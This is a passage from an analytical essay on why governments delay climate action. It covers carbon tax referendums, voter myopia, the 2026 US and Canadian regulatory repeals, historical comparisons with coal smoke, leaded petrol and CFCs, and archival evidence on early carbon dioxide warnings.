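
Mildenberger and colleagues found similar ignorance in Switzerland, which has charged for the carbon in heating fuels since 2008 and returns much of the money to residents as a discount on their health insurance bills. In 2021, 51.6 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a law that would have allowed a higher charge and added a tax on air tickets. Two years later, 59 per cent approved a law that set a target of net zero emissions by 2050 and subsidised new heating systems without introducing a new tax.

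Just before the 2010 election, Australia's prime minister, Julia Gillard, promised that there would be no carbon tax. In 2012 her government introduced a carbon price of A$23 a tonne, with tax cuts and higher pensions to compensate households. The opposition leader, Tony Abbott, centred his 2013 campaign on repeal, won the election and abolished the price in 2014. Many voters had reason to feel deceived, whatever they thought of climate change or the compensation.

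### What a ballot cannot separate

A Washington voter might have rejected the 2018 carbon fee because petrol would cost more, because she did not trust the state to spend the money, because one state's cuts would make little difference to the climate, or because the benefits were decades away. The result does not show which of these reasons voters had. Comparing it with the 2016 result does not show this either, because the use of the money, the opponents' spending, the endorsements and the people who voted had all changed.

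*A tragedy of the horizons?* (Silvi and Padilla Rosa, 2023) asked a representative sample of 1,000 American adults how they would vote on carbon taxes with different starting dates, emissions targets and uses of the revenue. Each person saw an estimate of the cost based on their income. A three-year delay in the start raised support by 7 percentage points, and a six-year delay raised it by 9. People who were more impatient on a separate test were less likely to support the tax and more likely to favour the six-year delay.

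A tax that starts later has to be higher to achieve the same result. When Silvi and Padilla Rosa included this increase, people weighed the delay against the higher tax and no longer wanted to postpone it indefinitely. Returning the revenue in cash also cancelled the effect of the delay, and even a tax of $80 a tonne could then win a majority.

Canada charged the same number of its own dollars and returned the money, but the policy did not last. Silvi and Padilla Rosa's participants read about the cost and the payment together, in a survey with no opposing campaign. Canadians had to notice the payment and believe the government's account of it while a major party told them they were losing money. Similar doubt also weakened support for delayed pension benefits in Jacobs and Matthews's experiment.

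Starting a carbon tax later changes only when people pay. To test the effect of a later harm, Tiezzi and Xiao (2016), as described by Silvi and Padilla Rosa, had 218 students trade a good that harmed others. The students were less likely to approve a tax on it when the harm came after they had finished trading. No government has offered voters two versions of the same carbon tax, one with benefits next year and one with benefits in 2080, so referendum results can't isolate the effect of delayed harm.

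The amount people say they will pay is also small. American households were willing to pay an average of $177 a year for a carbon tax in 2016, according to surveys that Silvi and Padilla Rosa cite. The country emits roughly 40 tonnes of carbon dioxide from energy per household, so $177 comes to a little over $4 a tonne. A carbon tax gets much more support when polls ask whether fossil fuel companies should pay it. In 2020, 68 per cent of registered voters said they should, probably in part because the question left out the voters' own bills.

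The best-supported reason for the refusals is the cost people expected to bear themselves. Distrust strengthens this objection because people who doubt the refund count only the cost. Party loyalty and campaigns affect whom people believe. A sense of unfairness clearly mattered in France, and Canada's exemption for heating oil probably hurt support too. Impatience plays a part when the cost is immediate, but these cases don't show that voters said no because the climate benefits were far away.

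### Voters reward relief more than prevention

Disaster spending can show whether voters value protection from future harm when no new tax is involved. Preparing for floods and storms protects the people who live in the area, so if they undervalue it, free-riding between countries cannot be the reason. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) combined records of disaster damage, federal spending and presidential election results for American counties between 1988 and 2004. They tested whether the president's party did better where the government had spent more on disaster relief, and whether it did better where the government had spent more on preparation.

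Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. They compared preparedness spending with later damage and estimated that each dollar saved about $15. If that $15 came ten years later on average, the dollar would be worth spending unless a voter discounted the future at more than about 31 per cent a year. Few economists would defend a rate that high, although Hardisty and Weber found a similar rate for small prizes a year away.

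Voters need not be that impatient to behave this way. A relief cheque arrives with the president's name in the news, but few people notice a flood that a new drain prevented. They may never have heard of the preparedness spending, in which case they can't reward a politician for it. The $15 saved per dollar is an average from a period when the government spent little on preparedness, and the first dollars probably went to the most useful projects. Spending a hundred times as much would save less per dollar.

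Whichever explanation is right, a president who wants votes still does better to spend on relief than on prevention. A carbon price is even less attractive, because nobody sees the damage it prevents, most of which would have occurred outside the country, and its cost appears on voters' fuel bills.

### Electoral systems and early costs

Some governments can survive an unpopular tax more easily than others. In *Institutions, Climate Change, and the Foundations of Long-Term Policymaking* (2022), the political scientist Jared Finnegan compared rich democracies and found that those with proportional representation, where a party's share of seats follows its share of votes, tend to have stricter climate policies. The countries with the strictest policies also had a tradition of bargaining between the government, employers and unions.

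Suppose a governing party has 55 of 100 seats, each from its own district, and won 12 of them by less than 4 points. If a fuel tax moved 2 voters in every 100 to the main opposition party, the governing party would lose those 12 seats and its majority. Under proportional representation, the same shift would reduce it from 55 seats to 53, and it would stay in office. Bargaining with industry also helps, because a government can offer firms compensation or a slower timetable and expect the agreement to last.

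In *Changing Prices in a Changing Climate* (2023), Finnegan also found that governments facing less electoral competition raised petrol taxes more. Both results partly fit the cases here. Canada and Australia, like France, elect their lower houses from single-member districts, while Sweden, which has one of the world's highest carbon prices, uses proportional representation.

It is hard to tell whether proportional representation leads to stronger climate policy, because only about twenty rich democracies have a long record and they seldom change their electoral rules. The Nordic countries also have high trust in government, which could explain both their climate policies and the success of their bargaining. Britain taxes petrol heavily even though it has single-member districts. Switzerland has proportional representation, but its voters rejected the government's climate law in a 2021 referendum.

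### The American repeals of 2026

Governments also reject climate costs without putting them to a vote. In February 2026 the EPA repealed all American greenhouse gas limits for cars and trucks. President Trump said the repeal would save $1.3 trillion. The agency's own analysis shows that the repeal's costs exceed those savings, as E&E News reported in *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback*.

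On 14 September the EPA repealed most of a 2024 rule on carbon dioxide from power plants, including the requirements for existing coal plants and the requirement that some new gas plants capture their carbon. EPA (2026) cited affordable, reliable electricity, $310 billion in projected savings, and the "best reading" of the Clean Air Act. The agency expected the repeal to make coal production for power plants more than ten times higher. Aaron Szabo, an EPA official, said that utilities could now decide based on cost "instead of being required to shut down facilities", according to ABC11's *EPA eliminates rule that limits planet-warming greenhouse gas emissions from power plants* (2026).

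When it first proposed the repeal, in *Repeal of Greenhouse Gas Emissions Standards for Fossil Fuel-Fired Electric Generating Units* (2025), the agency had also made the legal argument that emissions from American power plants do not contribute "significantly" to dangerous air pollution. It noted that they make up only about 3 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases. But about 33 sources of that size would make up all the world's emissions, and the same argument, much like a free-rider's, could apply to each.

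Critics dispute the repeal's claimed savings as well as its legal basis. Vickie Patton of the Environmental Defense Fund said the repeal would have "enormous costs" for health and safety, and that clean and reliable alternatives were widely available. In *Hidden Costs of Repealing EPA’s Carbon Pollution Standards for Power Plants*, Resources for the Future estimated that the repeal as first proposed would cost Americans a net $128.9 billion by 2050, counting only its effects on health and the power industry's finances.

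The agency expects 533 million extra tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2040, according to *Trump's Climate Rollbacks Will Keep US Emissions Higher for Longer* (Hirji, Roston and Pike, 2026). In 2023 it estimated the damage from a tonne emitted in 2030 at $230, which would put the total at about $123 billion. The claimed savings are $310 billion, so whether the savings outweigh the harm depends mostly on whether they are real and on how many people the extra soot will harm.

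Health and environmental groups sued within days, and states and cities followed on 1 October. The repeal was due to take effect on 16 November, and the court had not ruled by 3 November, according to Jones (2026), in *Power Plant Emissions Repeal Faces States*. The agency has also proposed to withdraw the findings that support its remaining limits on power plants, which would make it harder for a later president to restore them. Opponents of climate policy are now trying to bind their successors, which governments that want climate policy also struggle to do.

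### Canada's electric-car rule

In August 2026, the Canadian government proposed repealing a requirement that electric and plug-in hybrid cars make up 20 per cent of new models offered for sale in 2026 and all of them by 2035 (*Regulations Amending the Passenger Automobile and Light Truck Greenhouse Gas Emission Regulations*, 2026). Officials calculated the proposal's effects up to 2050.

| Effect of repeal | Canadian dollars |
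|---|---|
| Drivers avoid higher car prices and the cost of home chargers | $57.6 billion gain |
| Drivers lose fuel savings | $53.8 billion cost |
| Climate damage worldwide | $94.2 billion cost |
| Net effect | $90.3 billion cost |

Drivers would pay $53.8 billion more for fuel but save slightly more than that on cars and chargers, leaving them $3.8 billion better off. That gain is small enough that losing cheaper maintenance, which officials did not value, could cancel it. Almost all of the net cost is climate damage from an extra 326 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

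The Canadian government's stated reasons concern the next few years. The United States had put tariffs on Canadian cars, more than 90 per cent of which go to American buyers, and the car industry directly employs more than 125,000 people. Electric and plug-in cars had also fallen from about 14 per cent of Canadian sales in 2024 to 9 per cent in 2025. The government also promised new emissions standards that would bring electric cars to 75 per cent of sales by 2035 and 90 per cent by 2040. It estimates that the standards could prevent 145 million of the 326 million tonnes.

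Critics answer that the government is dropping its EV mandate before it has written a replacement. Sam Hersh of the campaign group Environmental Defence called the repeal "yet another gift to auto-industry lobbyists" in *Statement from Sam Hersh, Clean Transportation Program Manager* (2026). In the government's consultation, carmakers generally preferred other rules, except those that import only electric cars. The public comment period closed on 29 October, according to Canadian Auto Dealer's *Ottawa moves to repeal EV mandate as auto industry welcomes shift* (2026).

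Canada produces about 2 per cent of the world's output, so if damage is proportional to output, Canadians would bear about $1.9 billion of the $94.2 billion. Drivers would gain $3.8 billion, less whatever they lose on maintenance, so the repeal would be roughly neutral for Canada as a whole. A government that counted only harm to its own citizens would have had little reason to resist the carmakers.

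## Compared cases: coal smoke, leaded petrol and the ozone layer

If governments neglect climate damage mainly because it comes late and falls far away, they should have dealt quickly with pollution that was close and obvious. Coal smoke is a good test because it killed people within days in the towns that produced it, and anyone there could see and taste it. Leaded petrol did harm that was just as close but much harder to notice. Ozone-depleting chemicals did invisible damage worldwide that lasts for decades.

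### Working out how smoky a town was

Nobody measured air pollution across Victorian Britain, so economic historians infer it from what people did for a living. Beach and Hanlon (2018), in *Coal Smoke and Mortality in an Early Industrial Economy*, started from the 1851 census, which counted the workers in each industry in about 580 districts of England and Wales. They multiplied each industry's workforce by the coal it burned per worker and added up the results:

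coal burned in a district = sum over all industries of (workers × coal per worker)

*Pollution and Mortality in the 19th Century* (Hanlon, 2015), an earlier paper from the same research, takes the coal figures from an industrial survey of 1907. Potteries and brickworks burned about 49 tons of coal a year per worker, metal and engine works 44, textile mills 10 and tobacco factories 1. The method assumes that differences between industries in coal use per worker stayed much the same from 1851 to 1907.

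Hanlon compares five districts that each had between 62,000 and 72,000 people.

| District | Coal burned per worker, tons a year | Deaths per 1,000 people a year, 1851–60 |
|---|---|---|
| Stoke-upon-Trent | 26.4 | 28.1 |
| Durham | 14.3 | 22.7 |
| Macclesfield | 7.7 | 26.2 |
| Norwich | 5.7 | 24.3 |
| Bath | 3.2 | 21.6 |

Stoke, a pottery town, had a much higher death rate than Bath, a resort, but their residents differed in many ways besides the air they breathed. Macclesfield had more deaths than Durham, although it burned about half as much coal per worker.

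Beach and Hanlon isolated the effect of the smoke by comparing districts just downwind of big coal-burning areas, which got the smoke without the factories, jobs or slums, with similar districts just upwind, which got little of it. More people died in the downwind districts (Economic History Society, *Effects of Coal-Based Air Pollution on Mortality Rates*, 2018). A rise of one standard deviation in coal use, roughly the gap between a typical district and a distinctly smoky one, raised infant deaths by 6 to 8 per cent in 1851–60. Industrial coal accounted for about a third of the extra deaths in towns compared with the countryside. Most historians had blamed those extra deaths on dirty water, infection and bad food. In Manchester, Sheffield and Birmingham, industrial coal cut life expectancy by more than 5 per cent.

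The method could still give wrong results if poorer or sicker people moved downwind because homes there were cheaper. Hanlon's earlier paper reduces that worry by comparing people who did the same job in different places, and it also finds higher death rates where the air was smokier.

### What smoke cost the towns themselves

Smoke also made towns worse places to work. Hanlon (2016), in *Coal Smoke and the Costs of the Industrial Revolution*, followed 31 English cities from 1851 to 1911. He predicted each city's job growth from its mix of industries and how fast those industries grew elsewhere, and found that the cities whose coal use grew fastest fell short of the prediction. Over twenty years, a city whose coal use grew one standard deviation faster than average lost 21 to 26 percentage points of job growth, about half of what a typical city gained.

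In 1871 a parliamentary inquiry described cheap ways for factories to burn less coal. Hanlon estimates that the 31 cities would have had 1.5 million more residents by 1911 if such improvements had made coal use grow 10 per cent more slowly. Most of them would have come from the countryside or from Ireland and Scotland, so the figure measures how much less attractive smoke made the cities, not how many people it killed. Factory owners ignored the improvements because coal was cheap, the law was weak and other people bore most of the harm.

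Jeffrey Williamson argued in 1981 that the cost of coal smoke was trivial, because workers moved to smoky cities without demanding much extra pay, according to the Economics Observatory's *What can we learn from the role of coal*. On this view, controls would mostly have hurt the working class. Hanlon responds that workers do want more pay to put up with smoke, but smoke also makes them less productive, so employers offer less. These two effects can nearly cancel out, so a small pay gap is compatible with a large loss.

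### Fogs that killed thousands

In London the smoke sometimes killed people so fast that the deaths show up in weekly statistics. Cold, still air trapped the smoke over the city and turned it into a dense fog. Clay and Troesken (2010), in *Did Frederick Brodie Discover the World's First Environmental Kuznets Curve?*, looked for such fogs by calculating the normal death rate for each week between 1855 and 1910 and picking out the weeks far above it. They kept a week only if *The Times* had reported an unusually dense fog and they found no epidemic to explain the deaths.

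They found 32 such weeks. Each raised the death rate by at least a quarter, and the worst doubled it. In one week of February 1880, 3,376 Londoners died, 1,657 more than usual for that time of year. The foggy winter of 1890–91 killed 7,405 more people than normal, nearly twice the official toll of London's more famous smog of 1952.

After the fogs, deaths stayed slightly above normal for two weeks and then returned to normal. They would have dropped below normal if the fogs had killed only frail people who had days to live. Cold weather does not explain the deaths, since towns that were just as cold but less foggy had no such peaks. Hanlon (2024) estimates in *London Fog* that fogs caused at least one in every 200 deaths in London between 1866 and 1965.

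London's air improved somewhat after about 1890. In the winters of 1881–85 the city got 17 per cent as much bright sunshine as nearby country weather stations, but by 1906–10 it got 38 per cent. Clay and Troesken partly credit an 1891 law that let officials fine factories for dense smoke. Better stoking, cleaner Welsh coal and gas cookers probably helped, as did people moving to the suburbs, which spread the smoke more thinly. But deaths from bronchitis had started to fall ten years before the law, and they fell in the rest of the country too, so the law cannot explain all the improvement.

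### A century of weak smoke laws

Parliament knew early on that smoke was harmful. In June 1843 the MP William Mackinnon asked for a committee on factory smoke, according to Hansard, the official record of debates. A year later he told the Commons that the committee had found that smoke damaged health.

Each bill he then brought met similar resistance. In 1845 one MP called that year's bill impossible to carry out, and the government did not think it expedient. Another MP wanted an exemption for makers of Britannia metal, an alloy used for teapots, and a third had received many letters from Yorkshire asking him to oppose the bill. In 1849 the pottery manufacturer William Copeland said that a new bill would shut his works, although he had spent £1,200 on smoke-consuming patents.

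Parliament passed laws in 1853, 1866, 1875 and 1891, but they had little force. Mosley describes the gaps in *Clearing the air*. Factories only had to use the "best practicable means" of cutting smoke, which meant whatever the owner thought he could afford. Fines were so low that owners could pay them and keep polluting. The early laws exempted trades such as metal, brick and glass. Some laws covered only "black" smoke, as Hanlon notes in his 2016 paper, and owners avoided fines by saying that theirs was dark brown. Britain charged for smoke, much as governments now charge for carbon dioxide, but the charge was too small to change what people burned.

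Factory owners' power to block smoke control varied by city. Bowler and Brimblecombe, in *Control of Air Pollution in Manchester prior to the Public Health Act*, found that Manchester had hard-working smoke inspectors but that sympathy for industry kept the city from prosecuting consistently. They also think the technology of the time wasn't good enough. In Liverpool in the 1850s and 1860s, owners used the same arguments with far less success, according to Hawes (1998).

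Until 1956 no law restricted smoke from home fires, which by the 1930s produced more than half of the smoke in city air. Heating a room all winter with coal cost about half as much as with gas or electricity, and most families rented from landlords who saw no reason to pay for a new grate. Many people also loved open fires, which George Orwell defended in 1945 against the "noisy minority" who wanted to replace them. A family that gave up its coal fire paid the whole cost but still breathed its neighbours' smoke, so free-riding can occur within a single street.

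Seeing the smoke did not make people demand action either, since many took it as a sign of prosperity. In 1897 the chairman of Manchester's largest cotton firm called it the "incense of industry".

### The smog of 1952 and the Clean Air Act

From 5 to 9 December 1952, smog covered London and killed about 4,000 people by the official count, or perhaps 12,000 according to later research. The government still did not want a new law. In a November 1953 memorandum, the housing minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested setting up a committee and told his colleagues, "We cannot do very much, but we can seem to be very busy" (quoted in Farran, *The Great London Smog of 1952*).

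The committee, chaired by the industrialist Hugh Beaver, found that home fires were the largest source of the smoke and that smoke did £250 million of damage a year, not counting illness or deaths. In 1951 bronchitis killed 108 of every 100,000 people in England, compared with 5.5 in Norway and 2.2 in Denmark. When the government hesitated, the Conservative MP Gerald Nabarro introduced a private bill based on Beaver's report. Ministers responded with a weaker bill of their own, which became the Clean Air Act in July 1956.

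The Act let councils declare areas where households could burn only smokeless fuel. The Treasury paid 40 per cent of the cost of a new grate, the council 30 per cent and the owner or tenant the rest. Beaver's committee put the cost at about £10 a home. Britain had 12 to 14 million homes, so converting them all would have cost roughly £130 million, a one-off expense equal to about half the damage smoke did each year. This comparison makes the Act look slightly better than it was, because smokeless fuel cost more to burn and factories caused part of the damage. But even at several times the cost, the conversion would have paid for itself within a few years.

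Councils still took decades to finish the job, which Beaver had expected to take ten to fifteen years. By 1970 only twelve had finished. Smokeless fuel ran short, and the cost of a conversion rose to £70. In 1968 Parliament passed a second Act to make reluctant councils submit plans. London finished in 1980 and Greater Manchester in 1990.

American homes gave up coal much faster, in large part because natural gas became a cheap alternative. About 41 per cent of households heated with smoky bituminous coal in 1940, but only 9 per cent did by 1960. *Coal, Smoke, and Death* (Barreca, Clay and Tarr, 2014) traces much of the change to two wartime oil pipelines from Texas to the East Coast. After the war the government sold them to a company that used them for natural gas, and the price of gas in eastern cities fell sharply. Switching from coal to gas cost a household about $163, less than 5 per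 cent of a year's spending.

Barreca and colleagues measured the effect on health by comparing states that gave up a lot of coal with states that gave up little. They looked at whether winter deaths fell more than deaths in the rest of the year, because people burn heating coal mainly in winter. This comparison removes the effect of anything that improved health equally throughout the year, as new medicines might have. Between 1945 and 1960, burning less coal at home cut winter deaths by 1.25 per cent and winter infant deaths by 3.27 per cent, saving about 1,900 lives in each winter month. The true effect is probably larger, since the method misses most of the damage that builds up over years.

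### Lead in petrol

Petrol in early car engines often ignited unevenly, which drivers heard as a knock. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a small dose of tetraethyl lead stopped the knock, and leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. Doctors had known for centuries that lead is poisonous. In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died after breathing the compound, and more than thirty went to hospital.

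In May 1925 the US Surgeon General held a conference on leaded petrol. The physiologist Yandell Henderson and Alice Hamilton, a Harvard expert on industrial poisons, warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. A government committee then examined drivers and garage workers for a few months, found no good grounds for a ban and advised further study. The lead industry paid for most of that study over the next four decades.

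Alcohol also stopped engine knock, as General Motors' own researchers had found, and several European countries sold petrol mixed with it between the wars. But alcohol had to make up at least a tenth of the fuel, while a few grams of lead were enough for a gallon. General Motors also held a patent on the lead additive, and nobody could monopolise alcohol.

American policy changed only in the 1970s. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson had argued that ordinary Americans carried far more lead in their bodies than people in earlier ages. In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol gradually. New cars also needed unleaded petrol from 1975, because lead ruins the catalytic converters that clean their exhaust, so concern about smog also helped to remove lead. The average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37 per cent between 1976 and 1980, roughly in step with the lead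 in petrol. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than 170 million living Americans had breathed or swallowed harmful amounts of lead as small children, and that lead had lowered the population's average IQ by 2.6 points.

Other countries followed over the next half-century. Algeria was the last to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in July 2021. The UN Environment Programme estimates that ending its use prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year, although that figure is extrapolated from studies of a few countries, mainly the United States.

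Lead was physically close to people but distant in other ways. It came from cars outside their windows, but they couldn't see it in the exhaust, and no parent could tell that a child would have scored three points higher without it. Leaded petrol is therefore weaker evidence than coal smoke against the importance of distance.

### The ozone layer

Midgley also helped to develop chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, around 1930. They don't burn and aren't poisonous, so manufacturers used them in fridges, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland explained that CFCs drift up for years until strong sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Each chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone. The ozone layer filters out ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. Some CFCs last for about a century, and a can sprayed in Ohio does as much harm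 to the ozone layer over Australia as over Ohio.

CFCs' damage to the ozone layer was invisible, delayed and worldwide, and nobody had yet observed it when Molina and Rowland described it. Many Americans still stopped buying spray cans, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most of them. Other uses kept growing, and chemical firms spent years disputing the science. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists confirmed that CFCs had caused the ozone hole over Antarctica only after the signing. In 1990 governments strengthened the treaty to end CFC use entirely, and rich countries set up a fund to help poorer ones.

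Cutting ozone-depleting chemicals was worth the cost for the United States even if no other country did it. The EPA estimated in 1988 that the ozone treaty would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from avoided cancer deaths. Making the same cuts alone would still have brought it about $1.4 trillion, some 65 times the cost. Many of the people saved would be ones not yet born, but even a government that ignored nine tenths of the benefit would have gained $140 billion for its $21 billion. In the earlier ten-country example, by contrast, a country that made a $60 cut by itself got back only $20. The ozone treaty required little generosity between countries, so its success doesn't show that free-riding is easy to overcome.

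Few firms made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, produced about a quarter of the world's supply. In 1986 DuPont backed international limits. It thought it could develop replacements within about five years if regulation created a market for them, and it could sell them at a higher price. The Montreal Protocol also threatened to cut off trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. By the mid-1990s most rich countries had stopped making CFCs.

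Oil and coal companies are harder to win over, because other firms make the solar panels that would replace their fuel.

Ozone loss may have felt more immediate than its chemistry suggests, because a "hole" in the sky is easy to picture and people dread cancer. The image and the fear probably helped bring about the Montreal Protocol in 1987, but the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans seven years before anyone reported the hole.

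### The cases side by side

The table counts from the first clear warning by officials or scientists to the first national or international law that forced a large change.

| | Delay before harm | Who was harmed | Who paid to stop it | Was there a substitute? | Years from warning to law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal smoke (Britain) | Days to years | People in the same town or just downwind | Householders, taxpayers and factories | Yes, but dearer to use | 112 (1844–1956) |
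| Leaded petrol (United States) | Years to decades | City dwellers, above all children | Refiners and motorists, roughly a cent or two a gallon | Yes, known from the 1920s | 48 (1925–1973) |
| CFCs | Decades | People everywhere, especially those with pale skin | A few chemical firms and their customers | Yes for spray cans; within a few years for fridges | 13 (1974–1987) |
| Carbon dioxide | About ten years to most of the warming, then centuries of damage | People everywhere, especially in poor countries and later generations | Nearly everyone who uses energy | Good for electricity and most cars, poor for long flights | 61 so far (from 1965), with most emissions still unpriced |

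Governments took longest to act on coal smoke, the least distant of the three harms, and acted fastest on CFCs, whose harm was much more distant. The cost of stopping fits this order better than distance does. It was small for CFCs and lead but considerable for coal, and for carbon dioxide it extends to every part of the economy.

The last column depends heavily on the choice of dates. Britain acted on coal in less than four years if the count starts with the 1952 smog, and the United States acted on lead in eight if it starts with Patterson's work. The carbon dioxide row starts in 1965, when White House science advisers warned the president about it, and the wait would be 25 years if it ended with the first carbon tax, which Finland introduced in 1990. Other dates could easily change the order of coal and lead, but CFCs stay near the front unless the count for the other pollutants starts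 very late.

In Victorian Britain, most of the people who breathed the worst smoke could not vote, and the government did much less in general. That probably explains much of the delay in controlling coal smoke, but not all of it. Every adult could vote from 1928, yet the Clean Air Act did not come until 1956.

A known substitute is also not enough to ensure that a harmful product is replaced. Alcohol could have replaced lead in petrol from the start, but the firms that owned the lead patent had no way to profit from it. DuPont could make the replacement for its own product, CFCs, and came to support controls on them. Two firms' choices are weak evidence for a general rule, though they fit the account of organised opposition.

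### Were the cases chosen to fit?

Coal smoke was a nearby harm that governments ignored and CFCs were a distant one that they stopped, so these two cases alone would suggest that distance hardly matters. Other cases suggest the opposite. In the hot summer of 1858 the sewage in the Thames stank so badly that MPs could hardly use the rooms beside the river, and Parliament voted for new sewers within weeks. In 1961 the West German maker of thalidomide withdrew it within days of a public warning that it deformed babies. Asbestos kills people twenty to fifty years after they breathe it in, and Britain banned the last type in 1999, a century after its factory inspectors had first warned about the dust. A complete list of pollutants and poisons might well show that governments act more slowly when harm is delayed.

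How the cases were chosen matters less for a claim that allows no exceptions than for one about a general tendency. Manchester's smoke is enough to refute the claim that people always deal with harms that are close and visible, however the case was selected. But four hand-picked cases can't show how much delay matters compared with cost, because they all differ in cost, place, period and visibility at once. The argument that cheap substitutes bring quick laws has the same weakness.

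Comparisons within the coal case are more reliable on that point because they hold the pollutant fixed. American families gave up coal within twenty years once piped gas was cheap. British councils under the same Act moved at very different speeds, and the slowest were often in mining areas, where miners received coal as part of their pay. Miners lived with the same smoke as their neighbours, but switching to a smokeless fire meant giving up free fuel. In many northern mining towns the air cleared only after the pits began to close in the 1970s and 1980s.

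## Archives: what governments and fuel companies knew

Historians can read in Hansard why MPs resisted each bill on coal smoke. For carbon dioxide, they have memos, committee reports and company papers, many of which stayed private for decades. They can use these documents to check what presidents and oil executives had read before making their choices.

### A forecast for the year 2000

In November 1965 the White House published the President's Science Advisory Committee's *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment*, a report on pollution with an appendix on carbon dioxide. The oceanographer Roger Revelle led the group that wrote the appendix. One of its members, Charles Keeling, had been measuring carbon dioxide in Hawaii since 1958. The group added up the coal, oil and gas the world had burned, compared the total with the measurements, and found that about half of the carbon dioxide stayed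 in the air. They calculated that by 2000 the concentration would be 14 per cent above its nineteenth-century level if fuel use stopped growing, and 30 per cent above if it grew by 5 per cent a year. Their final estimate was 25 per cent, which they thought could warm the surface by 0.6 to 4°C.

In 2000 the carbon dioxide concentration was nearly 30 per cent above its mid-nineteenth-century level, and the world had warmed by roughly 0.7°C. Bay Planning Coalition's *LBJ and Roger Revelle 1965 Special Message* (2015) gives a rise of 15.5 per cent, but this is measured only from 1965, so it is not comparable with the forecast.

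Revelle's group acknowledged that the world had cooled by about 0.1°C between 1940 and 1960, although more than 40 per cent of the increase in carbon dioxide came in those years, and attributed the cooling to natural variation. It warned that changes in climate "could be deleterious from the point of view of human beings" and suggested spreading reflective particles over the oceans, at about $500 million a year for a 1 per cent change in the sunlight the Earth reflects. The group did not mention burning less fuel in its conclusions. Climate Files' *1965 President's Science Advisory Committee Report on Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide* notes that the committee suggested special taxes on polluters elsewhere in the same volume. Revelle's group did not apply this idea to carbon dioxide.

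### Carter's coal plan

On 7 July 1977 Press, President Jimmy Carter's science adviser, sent him a memo titled *Release of Fossil CO2 and the Possibility of a Catastrophic Climate Change* (Press, 1977). He wrote that carbon dioxide might reach 1.5 to 2 times its pre-industrial level within 60 years and warm the world by 0.5 to 5°C. By 2025, twelve years before the 60 years were up, it had reached about 1.5 times that level.

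Press warned that waiting was risky because no country could replace its fossil fuels quickly once the effects became obvious, soon after 2000, and the problem "could grow out of control". He advised against "emergency action" to limit fossil fuels but wanted long-term energy plans to allow for the risk, with more nuclear power and more research on solar.

A stamp on the memo indicates that Carter saw it. But James Schlesinger, soon to become the first energy secretary, told him the issue was "too uncertain" for a presidential initiative, the news site Deceleration reports.

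Carter had already committed to coal. *President's energy program and the job that needs to be done* describes his April plan to raise coal production by more than two thirds by 1985, to over a billion tons a year. The warning did not change this. After a long miners' strike the following winter, coal was still the "linchpin" of the plan, according to Time's *Energy*, and the goal was now 1.2 billion tons.

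Coal was supposed to free the United States from imported oil. Carter (1977), in *National Energy Plan Message of the President*, called the energy shortage an "invisible crisis" that would take decades to solve and asked Congress to start at once. He was evidently willing to ask for decades of effort against a threat few people could see, at least when it threatened American energy supplies. Stuart Eizenstat, his domestic policy adviser, has since described the policy's goals as conflicting, according to CleanTechnica's *The 1977 Climate Memo That Could Have Changed The Course Of History* (2022).

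Officials soon had figures for what the coal would emit. The energy plan had set up a committee on the health and ecological effects of burning more coal, and the committee asked a scientist at the Institute for Energy Analysis in Tennessee for a paper on carbon dioxide. Rotty (1977), in *The Atmospheric CO2 Consequences of Heavy Dependence on Coal*, calculated that, for the same energy, coal releases 74 per cent more carbon than natural gas and 17 to 34 per cent more than oil. Synthetic fuel made from coal releases more than twice as much as natural gas.

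Rotty also called the American contribution "hardly decisive", because the United States used a little less than a third of the world's energy. The EPA made much the same argument about American power plants in 2025. But Rotty added that American policy would probably influence other countries.

Exxon followed these discussions closely. In October 1977 Henry Shaw, an Exxon manager, reported to a colleague on a meeting of an energy department advisory group in Atlanta, according to Climate Files. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Rotty's institute, chaired it. The group decided that Schlesinger and Press must hear about the problem so they could explain its size to Carter.

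### What scientists could agree on

In 1977 a National Academy of Sciences panel reported that warming could reach 6°C over the next century or two and recommended much more research (Bennett, 1977, *NAS panel is concerned over atmospheric CO2 buildup*). Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, then asked the academy how reliable such forecasts were. In July 1979 a small group led by the meteorologist Jule Charney met for a few days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, to answer the question.

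Charney's group compared the two leading sets of climate models, which projected about 2°C and 4°C of warming if carbon dioxide doubled. The group chose 3°C as the most likely figure, give or take 1.5°C. It looked for neglected effects that could make the warming negligible and found none.

The 1979 Charney report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, put the most likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at about 3°C. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on climate, gave the same figure. The 1979 report gave no advice on fuel, but in its foreword the meteorologist Verner Suomi pointed out that the oceans would delay the warming, so "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late".

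In 1980 Congress passed the Energy Security Act, which offered up to $20 billion to support synthetic fuels, including fuels made from coal, and also asked the National Academy of Sciences to study carbon dioxide. In 1981, after Ronald Reagan became president, the government abruptly closed a federal research programme on the gas, according to the American Institute of Physics.

### The advice of 1983

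The academy published the study, *Changing Climate*, in October 1983. William Nierenberg, a physicist who ran the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, chaired the committee, whose members included Revelle, Nordhaus and Schelling. Nordhaus had been writing about climate change since 1975, earlier than any other economist, according to Tol. Tol found no record that Nordhaus and Schelling ever disagreed about it.

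Nordhaus wrote a chapter on future emissions with the economist Gary Yohe. They ran a simple model of world energy use many times, drawing new values for population, productivity, fuel costs and other uncertain quantities on each run. They estimated a one-in-twenty chance that atmospheric carbon dioxide would double before 2035, a one-in-four chance that it would double before 2050, and an even chance that it would double between 2050 and 2100. They also tested carbon taxes and concluded that only very high ones would make much difference to the concentration.

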